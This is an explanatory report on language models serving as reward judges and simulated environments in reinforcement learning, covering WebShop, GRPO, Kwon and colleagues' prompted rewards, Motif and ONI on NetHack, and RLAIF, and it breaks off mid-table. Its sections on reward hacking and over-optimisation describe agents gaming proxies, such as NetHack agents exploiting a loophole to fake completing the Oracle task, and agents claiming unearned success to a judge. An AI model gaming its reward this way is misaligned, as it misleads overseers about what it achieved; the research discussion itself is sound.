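# Language models as reward functions and as simulated environments for reinforcement learning

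## What reinforcement learning needs and what a language model can supply

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number that scores what it did, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Training therefore requires an environment that responds to the agent's actions and a reward that scores them. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote both as ordinary code. A large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, can now serve as either. It can grade a record of what the agent did, or generate a description of what happens after the agent's latest action.

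*The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024) traces the mathematics of reinforcement learning to mid-twentieth-century control theory. In 2015, neural networks called Deep Q-Networks reached human-level play on Atari games from raw pixels, which *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) treats as the turning point. A chatbot's answer doesn't come with a score as a game does, so developers trained a second network on human comparisons of answers and used its output as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) credits this method with the success of ChatGPT. Some developers then replaced the human annotators with another language model.

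### The parts of the problem

A shopping agent is a convenient example because *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides everything such an agent needs. It includes a copy of an online shop, with 1.18 million products scraped from Amazon, and 12,087 instructions written by paid crowd workers. One instruction is to find black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars.

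At each step the agent is in a state $s$, here a web page, and takes an action $a$, either typing a search query or clicking a button such as a product title, a size or "Buy". The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives each available action a probability. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts it. The transition function, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the probability of landing on page $s'$ after action $a$ on page $s$. In WebShop the same action on the same page always leads to the same place, but in a live shop the result can vary because stock runs out and prices change. A rollout, $\tau$, is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run, from the opening search page to the purchase.

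The reward function, $R(s, a)$, attaches a number to an action in a state. WebShop pays nothing until the agent clicks "Buy". It then compares the product with labels that the agent cannot see:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \mathbf{1}[\text{price within limit}]}{\text{attributes asked for} + \text{options asked for} + 1}$$

The sneaker instruction has two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit, so the denominator is 4. A waterproof black-and-blue sneaker at 80 dollars with a hard sole earns 0.75. The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ falls when text matching indicates that the product is the wrong kind. Partial credit can make the average score much higher than the rate of full success. The best agent Yao and colleagues trained averaged 62.4 points out of 100 but satisfied the whole instruction only 28.7%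 of the time, compared with 59.6% for human experts.

Rewards that arrive later can count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward once for every step that passes, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a purchase worth 0.75 on the fifth action counts for $0.9^4 \times 0.75 \approx 0.49$. The expected return $J$ is the average discounted total over all the rollouts that the policy and the environment might produce together:

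$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Reinforcement learning looks for a policy that makes $J$ large. When the policy is a chatbot, developers usually set $\gamma = 1$ and score the whole answer at once.

### How a score changes the policy

Most of the training in the chapters ahead uses some form of policy gradient. The agent produces rollouts, and the algorithm nudges the policy's parameters $\theta$ so that actions from good rollouts become more probable and actions from bad ones less so:

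$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes action $a_t$ more likely. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better than average the action turned out. The update moves the parameters in that direction if $A_t$ is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

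The formula does not include the transition function $P$. As Lambert shows, the probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating by $\theta$ removes every term in $P$, because the environment does not depend on the policy's parameters. The algorithm therefore needs sampled next states and rewards, but no equation for either. Anything that can produce a plausible next page and a score can supply them, and the update will run whether or not the page and the score are right.

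The advantage needs a baseline, some estimate of what an average attempt would earn. An older algorithm, PPO, trains an additional network of about the policy's own size to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the group's own average is the baseline:

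$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the agent tries the sneaker instruction eight times and receives rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.75, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.306. The perfect purchase gets an advantage of +1.63, the two at 0.75 get +0.82, the two at 0.5 get 0, the two at 0.25 get −0.82 and the failure gets −1.63. (Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation shrinks the extremes to ±1.53; *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention.) In the basic version, every token (word or fragment of a word) the policy wrote in a rollout shares the rollout's advantage, so a pointless detour on the way to a good purchase also becomes more likely.

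If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Near-ties cause more trouble. When seven attempts score 0.70 and one scores 0.71, the higher-scoring attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. This may be harmless when the reward comes from a hand-written formula, but when a scorer's marks vary by 0.01 or 0.02 from noise, GRPO can train on that noise as strongly as on a real difference in quality. One variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation for a related reason, though Lambert points out that this gives less weight to hard tasks on which only a few attempts succeed.

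Many training runs also charge the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. This is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions. The quantity to maximise becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\right]$$

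where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy, usually from before training. If the original model gave some search query a probability of 0.01 and the trained one gives it 0.5, the log ratio is about 3.9. With $\beta = 0.04$, the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*, choosing that query costs about 0.16 in reward. The penalty bites hardest on behaviour that the original model would hardly ever have produced. It has become less common all the same: Lambert reports that many developers switch it off when they train models to reason on problems with checkable answers.

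### Where the language model goes

A language model can stand in for $R$ or for $P$. In this report, a judge is a model that supplies a reward $\hat R$ in place of $R$. A simulator, or language world model, is a model $\hat P$ that predicts the environment's response in place of $P$. Training with both increases $J_{\hat P, \hat R}(\pi)$, but the intended objective is $J_{P, R}(\pi)$.

A language model is useful as a judge because many goals are hard to write as code. WebShop can check a price with one comparison. But suppose the shopping agent also writes to sellers, and its owner wants it to negotiate politely. A programmer could reward each use of "please", but the agent would then learn to overuse the word. Cao and colleagues write that even for conventional tasks, designing a reward takes much manual trial and error and often leads to unintended behaviour. A language model can use the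 instruction "score how politely the agent negotiated" almost as written, an idea that Kwon and colleagues tested in 2023.

Simulators are useful because reinforcement learning takes many attempts, which are hard to make in a real environment. On a live shop, each attempt waits for pages to load, some end with a credit card charge, and a reset can't undo a purchase. An agent that is still exploring may also do things nobody wants done on a real account. Yao and colleagues avoided these problems by building a copy of a shop by hand, and their agents performed about as well on amazon.com and ebay.com as in the copy. But building it took a large web scrape, a search engine and a pool of 670 product attributes that the researchers had reviewed, and agents can only learn shopping in it. Systems such as DreamGym instead have a language model write the environment's responses.

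A language model that judges badly gives the wrong reward to a run that really happened, whereas one that simulates badly produces a run that could not have happened in the real environment. For example, a simulated shop might accept an invented discount code, and the agent would then continue from that error. Cao and colleagues list the build-up of such prediction errors over longer horizons as a long-standing problem for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment.

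The evidence comes from two kinds of trained agent. Some are small networks that play a game or steer a robot, typically starting from random parameters. Others are language models that use tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines the second kind as a model plus a harness, the code that builds its prompts, calls external tools and keeps track of state. Pternea and colleagues made a similar distinction among 24 early studies, separating those that use reinforcement learning to improve a language model from those that use a language model to help train something else. Their categories for that help cover rewards, goals and policies, but not the environment.

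Results from one kind of agent may not hold for the other. A language-model agent produces text, and the wording can sway a judge that reads it, whereas a robot arm produces movements. Ordinary chatbot training also has no transitions, because the episode ends after one prompt and one answer. Such experiments can reveal a lot about judges but nothing about simulators. Multi-step tool use, in which actions alternate with observations and a reward arrives at the end, is much closer to the classical problem.

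### When the score is not the goal

The true reward, $R$, is the score that would express what the designers want. They seldom have it in usable form because human preferences are expensive, noisy and hard to observe (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*). Training therefore uses a proxy reward, $\hat R$, in its place. A judge's score is always a proxy, and Wang and colleagues warn that the judge's blind spots carry over into the reward. Hand-written formulas are also proxies. Under WebShop's formula, for example, a shoe that falls apart in a week can still earn full marks.

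Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward. WebShop's formula includes the factor $r_{\text{type}}$ to block one way of doing this. For example, a shopper might want plant-based meat that is cruelty-free and non-GMO, in a pack of two, under some price. Without the type check, butter that meets every other requirement would score 1, while plant-based meat that lacks only the non-GMO label would score 0.75, even though the shopper would prefer the plant-based meat.

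Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this kind of reversal into a formal definition. With the environment fixed, a proxy and a true reward are hackable if some pair of policies $\pi, \pi'$ satisfies

$$J_{\hat R}(\pi) < J_{\hat R}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_R(\pi) > J_R(\pi').$$

They then proved that if the policies may be any random mixture of actions, the only unhackable pairs are those in which one of the rewards is constant, and so useless. If only a finite set of policies is allowed, some non-trivial unhackable pair always exists. The first result is somewhat less damning than it sounds, because it shows only that a switch between policies can raise one reward while lowering the other, not that training would ever make that switch.

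*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues for a definition of reward hacking that starts from a reasonable proxy and sets a minimum for the true reward. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, the proxy must correlate with the true reward relative to a reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy, $J_R(\pi^*_{\hat R}) < J_R(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This test is more useful for someone deciding whether to train at all, because it compares the result of training with leaving the agent alone.

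Over-optimisation is training past the point where increases in the proxy reward still improve true performance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the term as a synonym for reward hacking, but the distinction is worth keeping. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates it with a toy calculation involving five possible outputs, where the proxy overrates two poor ones that are rare at the start. The initial policy has a true reward of 0.31. Optimising the proxy raises this to about 0.67, because the better outputs also become more likely at first, but stronger optimisation then lowers it to 0.40. That policy is over-optimised but still better than the initial one. Selecting ever more strongly for the proxy score eventually leaves only one overrated output, with a true reward near 0.10, far below that of the initial policy.

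Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy may score very well even on new examples, but the proxy used to score them is itself wrong.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found the same rise and fall in real language models. They used a large reward model in place of human opinion, trained smaller proxy models to imitate it, and optimised policies against the proxies. The large model served as a gold check, a trusted measure of true performance that is kept out of the training reward. Its score rose and then fell. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point. The penalty acted like stopping the run earlier, though they cautioned that this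 result might be sensitive to the training settings. Stopping early helps only if someone knows when to stop, and the proxy score can't be used to decide this because it keeps rising after the gold score peaks.

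## Prompting a language model to score an agent's behaviour

A developer can prompt an existing language model to judge an agent's behaviour instead of training a new model to do it. The prompt describes the desired behaviour and asks whether the agent's latest run shows it. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method using GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Pternea and colleagues list it as the first use of a large language model to design an agent's reward. Some earlier researchers had trained their own model to predict whether an agent's actions matched a written description, and turned its predictions into extra rewards during the task.

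The motivating example is an agent that negotiates a salary. A working mother fighting for a livable wage may want a stubborn agent, while a new hire who hopes to get on with the company may prefer a versatile one. Versatility is hard to express as a formula, and learning a reward function from labelled examples takes a lot of data for each new user.

### The loop

The user states the objective once, before training, as a description or a few examples. The program then repeats five steps:

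1. The agent produces a rollout $\tau$.
2. A parser $f$, a short piece of code, turns the rollout into text.
3. The program joins four texts into a prompt: the task description $\rho_1$, the user's objective $\rho_2$, the rollout $\rho_3 = f(\tau)$, and a question $\rho_4$ about whether the rollout meets the objective.
4. The language model answers, and a second parser $g$ looks for "Yes" or "No" in the answer and returns 1 or 0.
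5. The training algorithm takes that number as the reward and updates the policy.

With $+$ for joining texts, the reward is

$$\hat R(\tau) = g\big(\text{LLM}(\rho_1 + \rho_2 + f(\tau) + \rho_4)\big).$$

Only the policy changes during training. The method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. If GPT-3's answer contained neither word, which was rare, Kwon and colleagues skipped that rollout.

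Developers of web-browsing agents now use much the same loop with stronger models. In *Weblica* (2026), GPT-4o receives the task description, the agent's actions and the resulting screenshots, and judges whether the agent completed the task. *OpenWebRL* (2026) also checks format, giving a run a positive reward only if its tool calls are valid and the judge finds that it succeeded. Calling a large model on every run is expensive, so the developers trained a smaller, 8-billion-parameter judge on 12,500 runs labelled by GPT-4.1.

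### A complete prompt

The most complex of the three tasks in Kwon and colleagues' study is a negotiation game called DealOrNoDeal. Alice, the agent in training, and Bob, a fixed model, divide some books, hats and balls. Their values for the items are private and differ, and each can earn at most 10 points. A proposal lists what the speaker wants to keep. The original prompts record moves in a compact notation such as `propose: book=1 hat=1 ball=4`. A whole prompt for the style "stubborn" follows, with the notation put into words.

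| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Task | Alice and Bob are negotiating how to split some books, hats and balls. |
| Objective, example 1 | There are 2 books, 1 hat and 4 balls. A book, a hat and a ball are worth 1, 4 and 1 to Alice and 0, 6 and 1 to Bob. Bob proposes 1 hat and 2 balls. Alice proposes 1 book, 1 hat and 4 balls. Bob proposes 1 hat. Alice proposes 1 book, 1 hat and 4 balls. Bob agrees. Alice gets 9 points and Bob 0. Is Alice a stubborn negotiator? Yes, because she kept making the same proposal: 1 book, 1 hat and 4 balls. |
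| Objective, example 2 | There are 2 books, 1 hat and 4 balls, worth 1, 4 and 1 to Alice and 4, 2 and 0 to Bob. Bob proposes 2 books and 1 hat. Alice proposes 1 book, 1 hat and 4 balls. Bob agrees. Alice gets 9 points and Bob 4. Is Alice a stubborn negotiator? No, because she did not keep making the same proposal. |
| Objective, example 3 | There are 1 book, 4 hats and 1 ball, worth 3, 1 and 3 to Alice and 10, 0 and 0 to Bob. Alice proposes 1 book and 4 hats. Bob proposes 1 book. Alice proposes 1 book and 1 ball. Bob proposes 1 book. Alice insists on 4 hats and 1 ball. Bob agrees. Alice gets 7 points and Bob 10. Is Alice a stubborn negotiator? No, because she did not keep making the same proposal. |
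| Rollout to score | There are 1 book, 1 hat and 3 balls, worth 0, 1 and 3 to Alice and 1, 0 and 3 to Bob. Bob proposes 3 balls. Alice agrees. Alice gets 1 point and Bob 9. |
| Question | Is Alice a stubborn negotiator? |

The right answer is "No" because Alice accepted the first offer, and the parser turns that answer into a reward of 0. In the first two examples, Alice demands the same items and ends with 9 points, but she repeats the demand only in the first, so GPT-3 can't distinguish the examples by her score or by how much she asked for.

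### Three tests

Kwon and colleagues measured labelling accuracy, which is the share of the judge's rewards during training that match the true reward, and agent accuracy, which is how often the trained agent's behaviour satisfies the true reward. They chose objectives that they could write as code so that they had a true reward to compare with. They used this code only for evaluation and to train a reference agent.

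In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. The agent plays the second player and has to learn when its user would turn down an unfair offer. Some simulated users reject anything under 30% or 60% of the money, others anything under 10 or 100 dollars, and one type rejects everything except an even split. The prompt contained either ten labelled examples or a single example with an explanation. The baseline was a small neural network trained on the same examples. With ten examples, it labelled about as well as GPT-3, but with one it did much worse.

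The matrix games are four classics of game theory: Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Stag Hunt and Battle of the Sexes. Each has four possible outcomes, and the agent picks one. GPT-3 received no examples, only the name of an objective:

- total welfare, the largest sum of payoffs
- equality, the same payoff for both players
- Rawlsian fairness, the best result for whichever player gets less
- Pareto-optimality, where no player can gain without the other losing

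The baseline was GPT-3 with the objective left out of the prompt. Kwon and colleagues tuned the prompt's wording on Battle of the Sexes, one of the four test games, which may have slightly inflated the result.

In DealOrNoDeal, Alice had to learn one of four negotiating styles from three examples. The styles were versatile (never making the same proposal twice), stubborn (repeating the same proposal), competitive (getting more points than Bob) and push-over (getting fewer points than Bob). Her policy had learned to imitate human negotiators before reinforcement learning began. The baseline was again a small network trained on the same examples.

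| Task | Labelling accuracy, GPT-3 | Labelling accuracy, baseline | Agent accuracy, GPT-3 | Agent accuracy, baseline | Agent accuracy, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Matrix games | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| DealOrNoDeal | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.84 |

These figures are averages over the objectives in each task and over three training runs, and the individual results vary a lot. In the negotiation task, training on the true reward doesn't guarantee the highest score. Agents trained on the true "competitive" reward ended more negotiations without a deal, which leaves both sides with zero and counts as a failure.

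The trained styles were easy to tell apart. Competitive agents finished 2.92 points ahead of Bob on average, and push-overs finished 2.95 points behind. In a typical negotiation, 99% of a versatile agent's utterances were unique, compared with 52% of a stubborn one's. Because the judge's verdict had replaced the game's points as the reward, a stubborn Alice had no particular reason to close a deal, and she reached one in only 82% of negotiations. In one sample, she made the same demand five times, then dropped one ball from it, and still ended with nothing.

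Kwon and colleagues also ran a small study with no formula to compare against. Ten people each chose a style, such as "polite" or "ambitious", either from the list or their own. They picked three sample negotiations, marked whether each showed the style, and briefly explained why. The researchers trained one agent on those examples and another on the same examples with the answers flipped. On ten new negotiations, the participants rated the first agent's fit with their style at 3.72 out of 5 on average and the flipped agent's at 1.56. The gap is large for such a small study, but an agent trained to do the opposite is easy to beat. An agent that only maximised its points would have been a harder comparison.

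### Why accurate labels and accurate agents come apart

In the matrix games, agents were right 88% of the time although they learned from labels that were only 61% accurate. This happened because an agent needs only one correct outcome, while the judge has to find all of them. In Chicken, for example, the payoffs of the four outcomes are (2, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (0, 0), and the first three are Pareto-optimal. A judge that accepts only (2, 2) misses two correct outcomes, but an agent that always picks (2, 2) is always right.

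More generally, let $G$ be the set of outcomes that meet the objective and $\hat G$ the set that the judge accepts. If the agent is equally likely to settle on any accepted outcome, then

$$\text{agent accuracy} = \frac{|G \cap \hat G|}{|\hat G|},$$

which is the share of the judge's acceptances that are correct. Rejecting a good outcome costs nothing here as long as the judge accepts another one. Accepting a bad outcome is expensive: if the judge accepts (2, 2) and (0, 0), the agent ends up at (0, 0) half the time. A single accuracy figure mixes the two kinds of error. The GPT-4o judge in *Weblica*, for instance, agreed with human evaluations 88% of the time, but that number alone doesn't reveal how many of the disagreements were failed runs that it passed. This is why people who test judges report a false-positive rate, the share of bad outputs that the judge accepts.

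A judge can also be too strict to train an agent well. For the "versatile" style, the small baseline network labelled rollouts about as accurately as GPT-3, but its agents did much worse. The network answered "No" 96% of the time. About 70% of the rollouts were not versatile, so a judge that always answered "No" would have been about 70% accurate while giving every rollout the same reward. The baseline came close to this, so its agents had almost no differences in reward to learn from.

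The problem is easy to quantify for GRPO, which Kwon and colleagues did not use. If a judge accepts 4% of rollouts at random, the chance that it rejects all eight in a group is $0.96^8 \approx 0.72$, so nearly three quarters of groups provide no learning signal. If the judge accepts 30%, that chance falls to about 6%.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a general version of this. They considered the reward variance, meaning how widely the scores spread over the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. The time that policy-gradient training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

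$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

For a yes/no reward with acceptance rate $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$. A judge that accepts 4% of outputs gives a variance of 0.038, and one that accepts 30% gives 0.21, which makes the minimum time about 1.8 times longer for the stricter judge. This is only a lower bound, and the proof assumes exact gradients, which real training has to estimate from samples. The bound holds for any scorer, even one that ranks every pair of outputs correctly, so training with a perfectly accurate scorer can be slower than training with an inaccurate one whose scores are further apart. The variance also depends on the policy, so a judge that works well for training one model may lead to very slow training for another. Experiments on language models of up to 8 billion parameters fitted the theory.

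GPT-2, which is older and much smaller than GPT-3, gave another mismatch between label accuracy and agent accuracy in Kwon and colleagues' negotiation task. Its labels were 15 percentage points less accurate than GPT-3's, but the agents trained on them were 49 points less accurate. Its labels were also 24 points more accurate than the baseline network's, yet its agents did slightly worse than the baseline's.

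### Choices in writing the prompt

A short description is enough when the objective is a concept the model has already learned. Kwon and colleagues prompted GPT-3 to define each of four matrix-game objectives before applying it. It defined three correctly and Rawlsian fairness only partly correctly. Agents reached perfect accuracy on total welfare and equality but 75% on Rawlsian fairness and Pareto-optimality, so GPT-3 did not always apply an objective correctly even when it had defined it correctly.

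Examples suit objectives that are harder to describe, such as the exact share of the money that someone would find insulting. Three examples were enough for GPT-3 in the negotiation task, but the baseline network needed hundreds more to label as accurately.

Explanations had the largest effect. With a single example in the Ultimatum Game, removing the explanation lowered labelling accuracy by about 32 percentage points and agent accuracy by about 29. The content of the explanation accounts for much of this drop. In the published prompt, the second player rejects an offer of $0.22 out of $10, and the explanation adds that $0.22 is less than $3. The example alone fits any cut-off above $0.22, but the explanation nearly states the rule being tested, which is to reject offers below 30%. The baseline network never received the explanation because it took only numbers as input. The experiment therefore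 shows that a language model can use a rule stated in passing, but not that it can infer the rule from one case. The explanations for "stubborn" likewise come very close to the definition that Kwon and colleagues used to check the labels.

Other parts of the prompt mattered less. GPT-3's labelling accuracy on "stubborn" was 0.97. Accuracy averaged 0.91 with synonyms, including the obscure "froward", and was 0.93 with different example negotiations. Changing or removing the explanations lowered accuracy to 0.79. In the Ultimatum Game, leaving out the task description helped slightly with one example and hurt slightly with ten.

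A judge model can write its explanation before or after its verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders using current models. They used GRPO to train small language models on medical and scientific questions, while a judge checked each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A larger model then graded the results. Giving the verdict first produced the best average score, or tied for it, in 12 of 16 comparisons, including all eight with the weaker judge but only four of the eight with the stronger one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then give a verdict that follows it. Checking all the criteria in one call uses less compute, but they found that it usually trained worse policies than a separate call for each criterion.

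The order of the options also affects the model's labels. When Kwon and colleagues scrambled which payoffs went with which actions in the matrix games, GPT-3's lead over the baseline in labelling accuracy fell from 48 to 36 points. They suspect that these well-known games appeared in GPT-3's training data in their usual layout. Scrambling changes both an outcome's position and the actions attached to it, so this test can't show whether the drop came from an unfamiliar layout or from a preference for certain positions.

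*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) measured how a score's place in the list of options affects how often judges choose it. Judges chose a score from 1 to 5, and the list was rotated so that each score appeared equally often in each place. An unbiased judge would then choose each place 20% of the time. On one set of news summaries, Google's Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31% of the time and the first only 12%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first place, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose all five almost equally often. Reordering the list alone changed which answer came top on 15% to 41% of prompts. Averaging over several random orders reduces the error for some judges, and for those judges three orders give about two thirds of the improvement that ten give.

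Kwon and colleagues counted their yes/no output as a limitation, and newer results mostly support that view. Zhang and colleagues compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. Training on ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge. Yet that judge's ratings agreed with reference labels from three larger models less often than its true/false verdicts did. Ratings probably worked better for training because they produced fewer ties within GRPO's groups. Most of the gains were small. One of the largest raised a policy's score on research questions from 0.557 to 0.589.

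*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) gives a different argument for finer grades. Suppose the judge has an internal score for each criterion and passes anything above a cut-off. Training could then push scores further from the cut-off, or closer to it, without changing any verdicts. A middle grade adds a second cut-off, which makes these changes detectable if the scores follow a normal distribution. Cole recommends rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 as a minimum. No scale, however fine, can distinguish real improvement from a change, such as flattery, that raises the scores on all criteria together as real improvement would.

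The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), which describes training an agent to write research reports, instead converted its judge's "partially satisfied" grade to pass or fail. Judges had agreed less with each other and with human experts on that category. Middle grades are worth keeping only if they are reasonably reliable, because GRPO can train strongly on noise.

### How hard the tests pushed the judge

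Kwon and colleagues showed that a prompted model can supply a usable reward, but they tested this in easy settings. The Ultimatum Game and the matrix games each consist of a single decision. Negotiations could run to 100 steps, though the published samples end within a dozen moves. Except in the ten-person study, the objectives were also simple enough to write as code. The evaluation required this, but it excludes the cases where a language model judge would be most useful.

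To reduce the number of queries, the researchers collected GPT-3's answers for the two simpler games in advance and reused them throughout training. The reward in those games was therefore a fixed table of labels. An agent could benefit from a mistake already in the table, but it could not discover new behaviour that would mislead GPT-3. Only the negotiation task required GPT-3 to score new behaviour as the policy changed.

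Training was also short, at 10,000 steps in the Ultimatum Game, 500 in the matrix games, and a single pass through 250 negotiation set-ups. Gao and colleagues saw true performance fall only after a policy had moved some distance from its starting point, and policies trained this briefly may not move that far. Alice also had few actions to choose from, since she could only propose, insist, agree, disagree or end the conversation. The judge in *OpenWebRL*, by contrast, reads a final response that the agent writes in its own words, so the agent can claim success it has not had.

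## Other ways to get a reward from a language model

Kwon and colleagues called the language model for every negotiation they scored. That is practical for a few hundred short negotiations, but some agents train for billions of steps. A single score at the end of a long run also doesn't show which steps helped. Researchers have therefore looked for rewards that need fewer calls or carry more detail. In several of these methods, the language model processes a small sample, and something that needs less compute, such as a small network or a short program, calculates the reward at every step.

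### Comparisons distilled into a small model

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 in which runs can last tens of thousands of steps and most tasks give a reward only on completion. The game prints a short message, such as "You find a hidden door," on 10% to 20% of screens. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) turned these messages into a reward. They collected about 10 million observations from an existing agent and drew 500,000 pairs. For each pair, they asked Llama 2, an open model from Meta, which message, if either, was more likely to mean progress in the game.

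They then trained a small network $r_\phi$ to score observations so that its scores agreed with those answers. The link between scores and answers is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

$$P_\phi(o_1 \succ o_2) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(o_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(o_1)} + e^{r_\phi(o_2)}}$$

If one observation scores 1 point more than another, the formula gives it a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 points gives it 88%. With $y$ for Llama's answer, training minimises

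$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}[y{=}1]\log P_\phi(o_1 \succ o_2) + \mathbf{1}[y{=}2]\log P_\phi(o_2 \succ o_1) + \mathbf{1}[y{=}\varnothing]\,\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\log P_\phi(o_1 \succ o_2) + \log P_\phi(o_2 \succ o_1)\big)\Big].$$

The last term applies to "neither" answers and is smallest when both observations get the same score. Once the network is trained, its output serves as the agent's reward, either alone or added to the game's reward, and Llama is no longer needed.

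The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged. This makes the raw output a poor reward. Klissarov and colleagues normalised the scores, set the lower half to zero, and divided the rest by $N^3$, where $N$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. The second appearance of a message therefore gives an eighth of the reward of the first. Without this division, agents got stuck in endless loops around weapons and armour they had no action for picking up.

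Agents trained only on this reward reached a higher game score than agents trained on the game score. Changing one sentence of the prompt also changed the agents' behaviour. When the prompt stated a preference for gold, agents collected 106% more gold than when it stated no preference, and a preference for combat raised kills by 150%.

The hardest task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Nobody had reported progress on it without human demonstrations. With the game's reward added, Motif's agents succeeded about 30% of the time, but they almost never left the first level. They killed a monster called a yellow mold, ate its corpse, and began to hallucinate. They then avoided fights until a nearby monster took on the Oracle's appearance, which the game's code counted as completing the task.

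That loophole was in the game's reward, but agents trained on that reward alone never found it. Adding Motif's reward taught agents to survive long enough to exploit it. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because each reward led to acceptable behaviour by itself. When they reworded the prompt without really changing its meaning, the agents went down the dungeon as intended. It's hard to see how anyone could have predicted that from the two prompts. The learned reward was also flawed in that it generally favoured longer messages.

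Motif also needs a varied set of observations before it can start. Klissarov and colleagues got theirs from an agent that had trained for a billion steps on the game score, so they needed one workable reward in order to build another. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, removed this requirement with a system called ONI. A separate server runs a smaller Llama model and labels messages while the agent plays, and the agent trains on

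$$\bar r(o_t) = r(o_t) + \beta \, r^{\text{int}}(o_t),$$

where $r$ is the game's reward, $r^{\text{int}}$ comes from the labels, and $\beta$ sets the balance. In a run of two billion steps, which took 19 to 20 hours, the server labelled about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of the total number of steps. At that speed, labelling every step separately would have taken more than five years.

Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of turning labels into $r^{\text{int}}$. The simplest is a lookup table of messages that the model has marked helpful or unhelpful, with a reward of 0 for any message not yet in it. The second trains a small classifier on those labels, and the third uses Motif's pairwise loss. The classifier matched Motif on three of four tasks and did worse only on the Oracle. The lookup table came close because early NetHack messages repeat a lot, but its performance collapsed with only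 1% of the labels, while the classifier still worked. Pairwise ranking was not clearly better than yes/no labels. It also failed completely when the researchers removed duplicate messages before sampling pairs, probably because very common messages, such as the blank one, then appeared in too few comparisons.

Developers train chat models in the same way, using a language model to compare two answers to a prompt instead of two game messages. They call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) trained its reward model on a mixture of human and AI preferences. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human and AI labels directly, using Google's PaLM 2 models. The researchers showed the labelling model each pair in both orders and averaged the results to offset its bias towards one position. They used the probabilities the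 model gave to "1" and "2" as the label, so a label could be 0.6 to 0.4 instead of a flat choice.

| Human evaluation | Starting model | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
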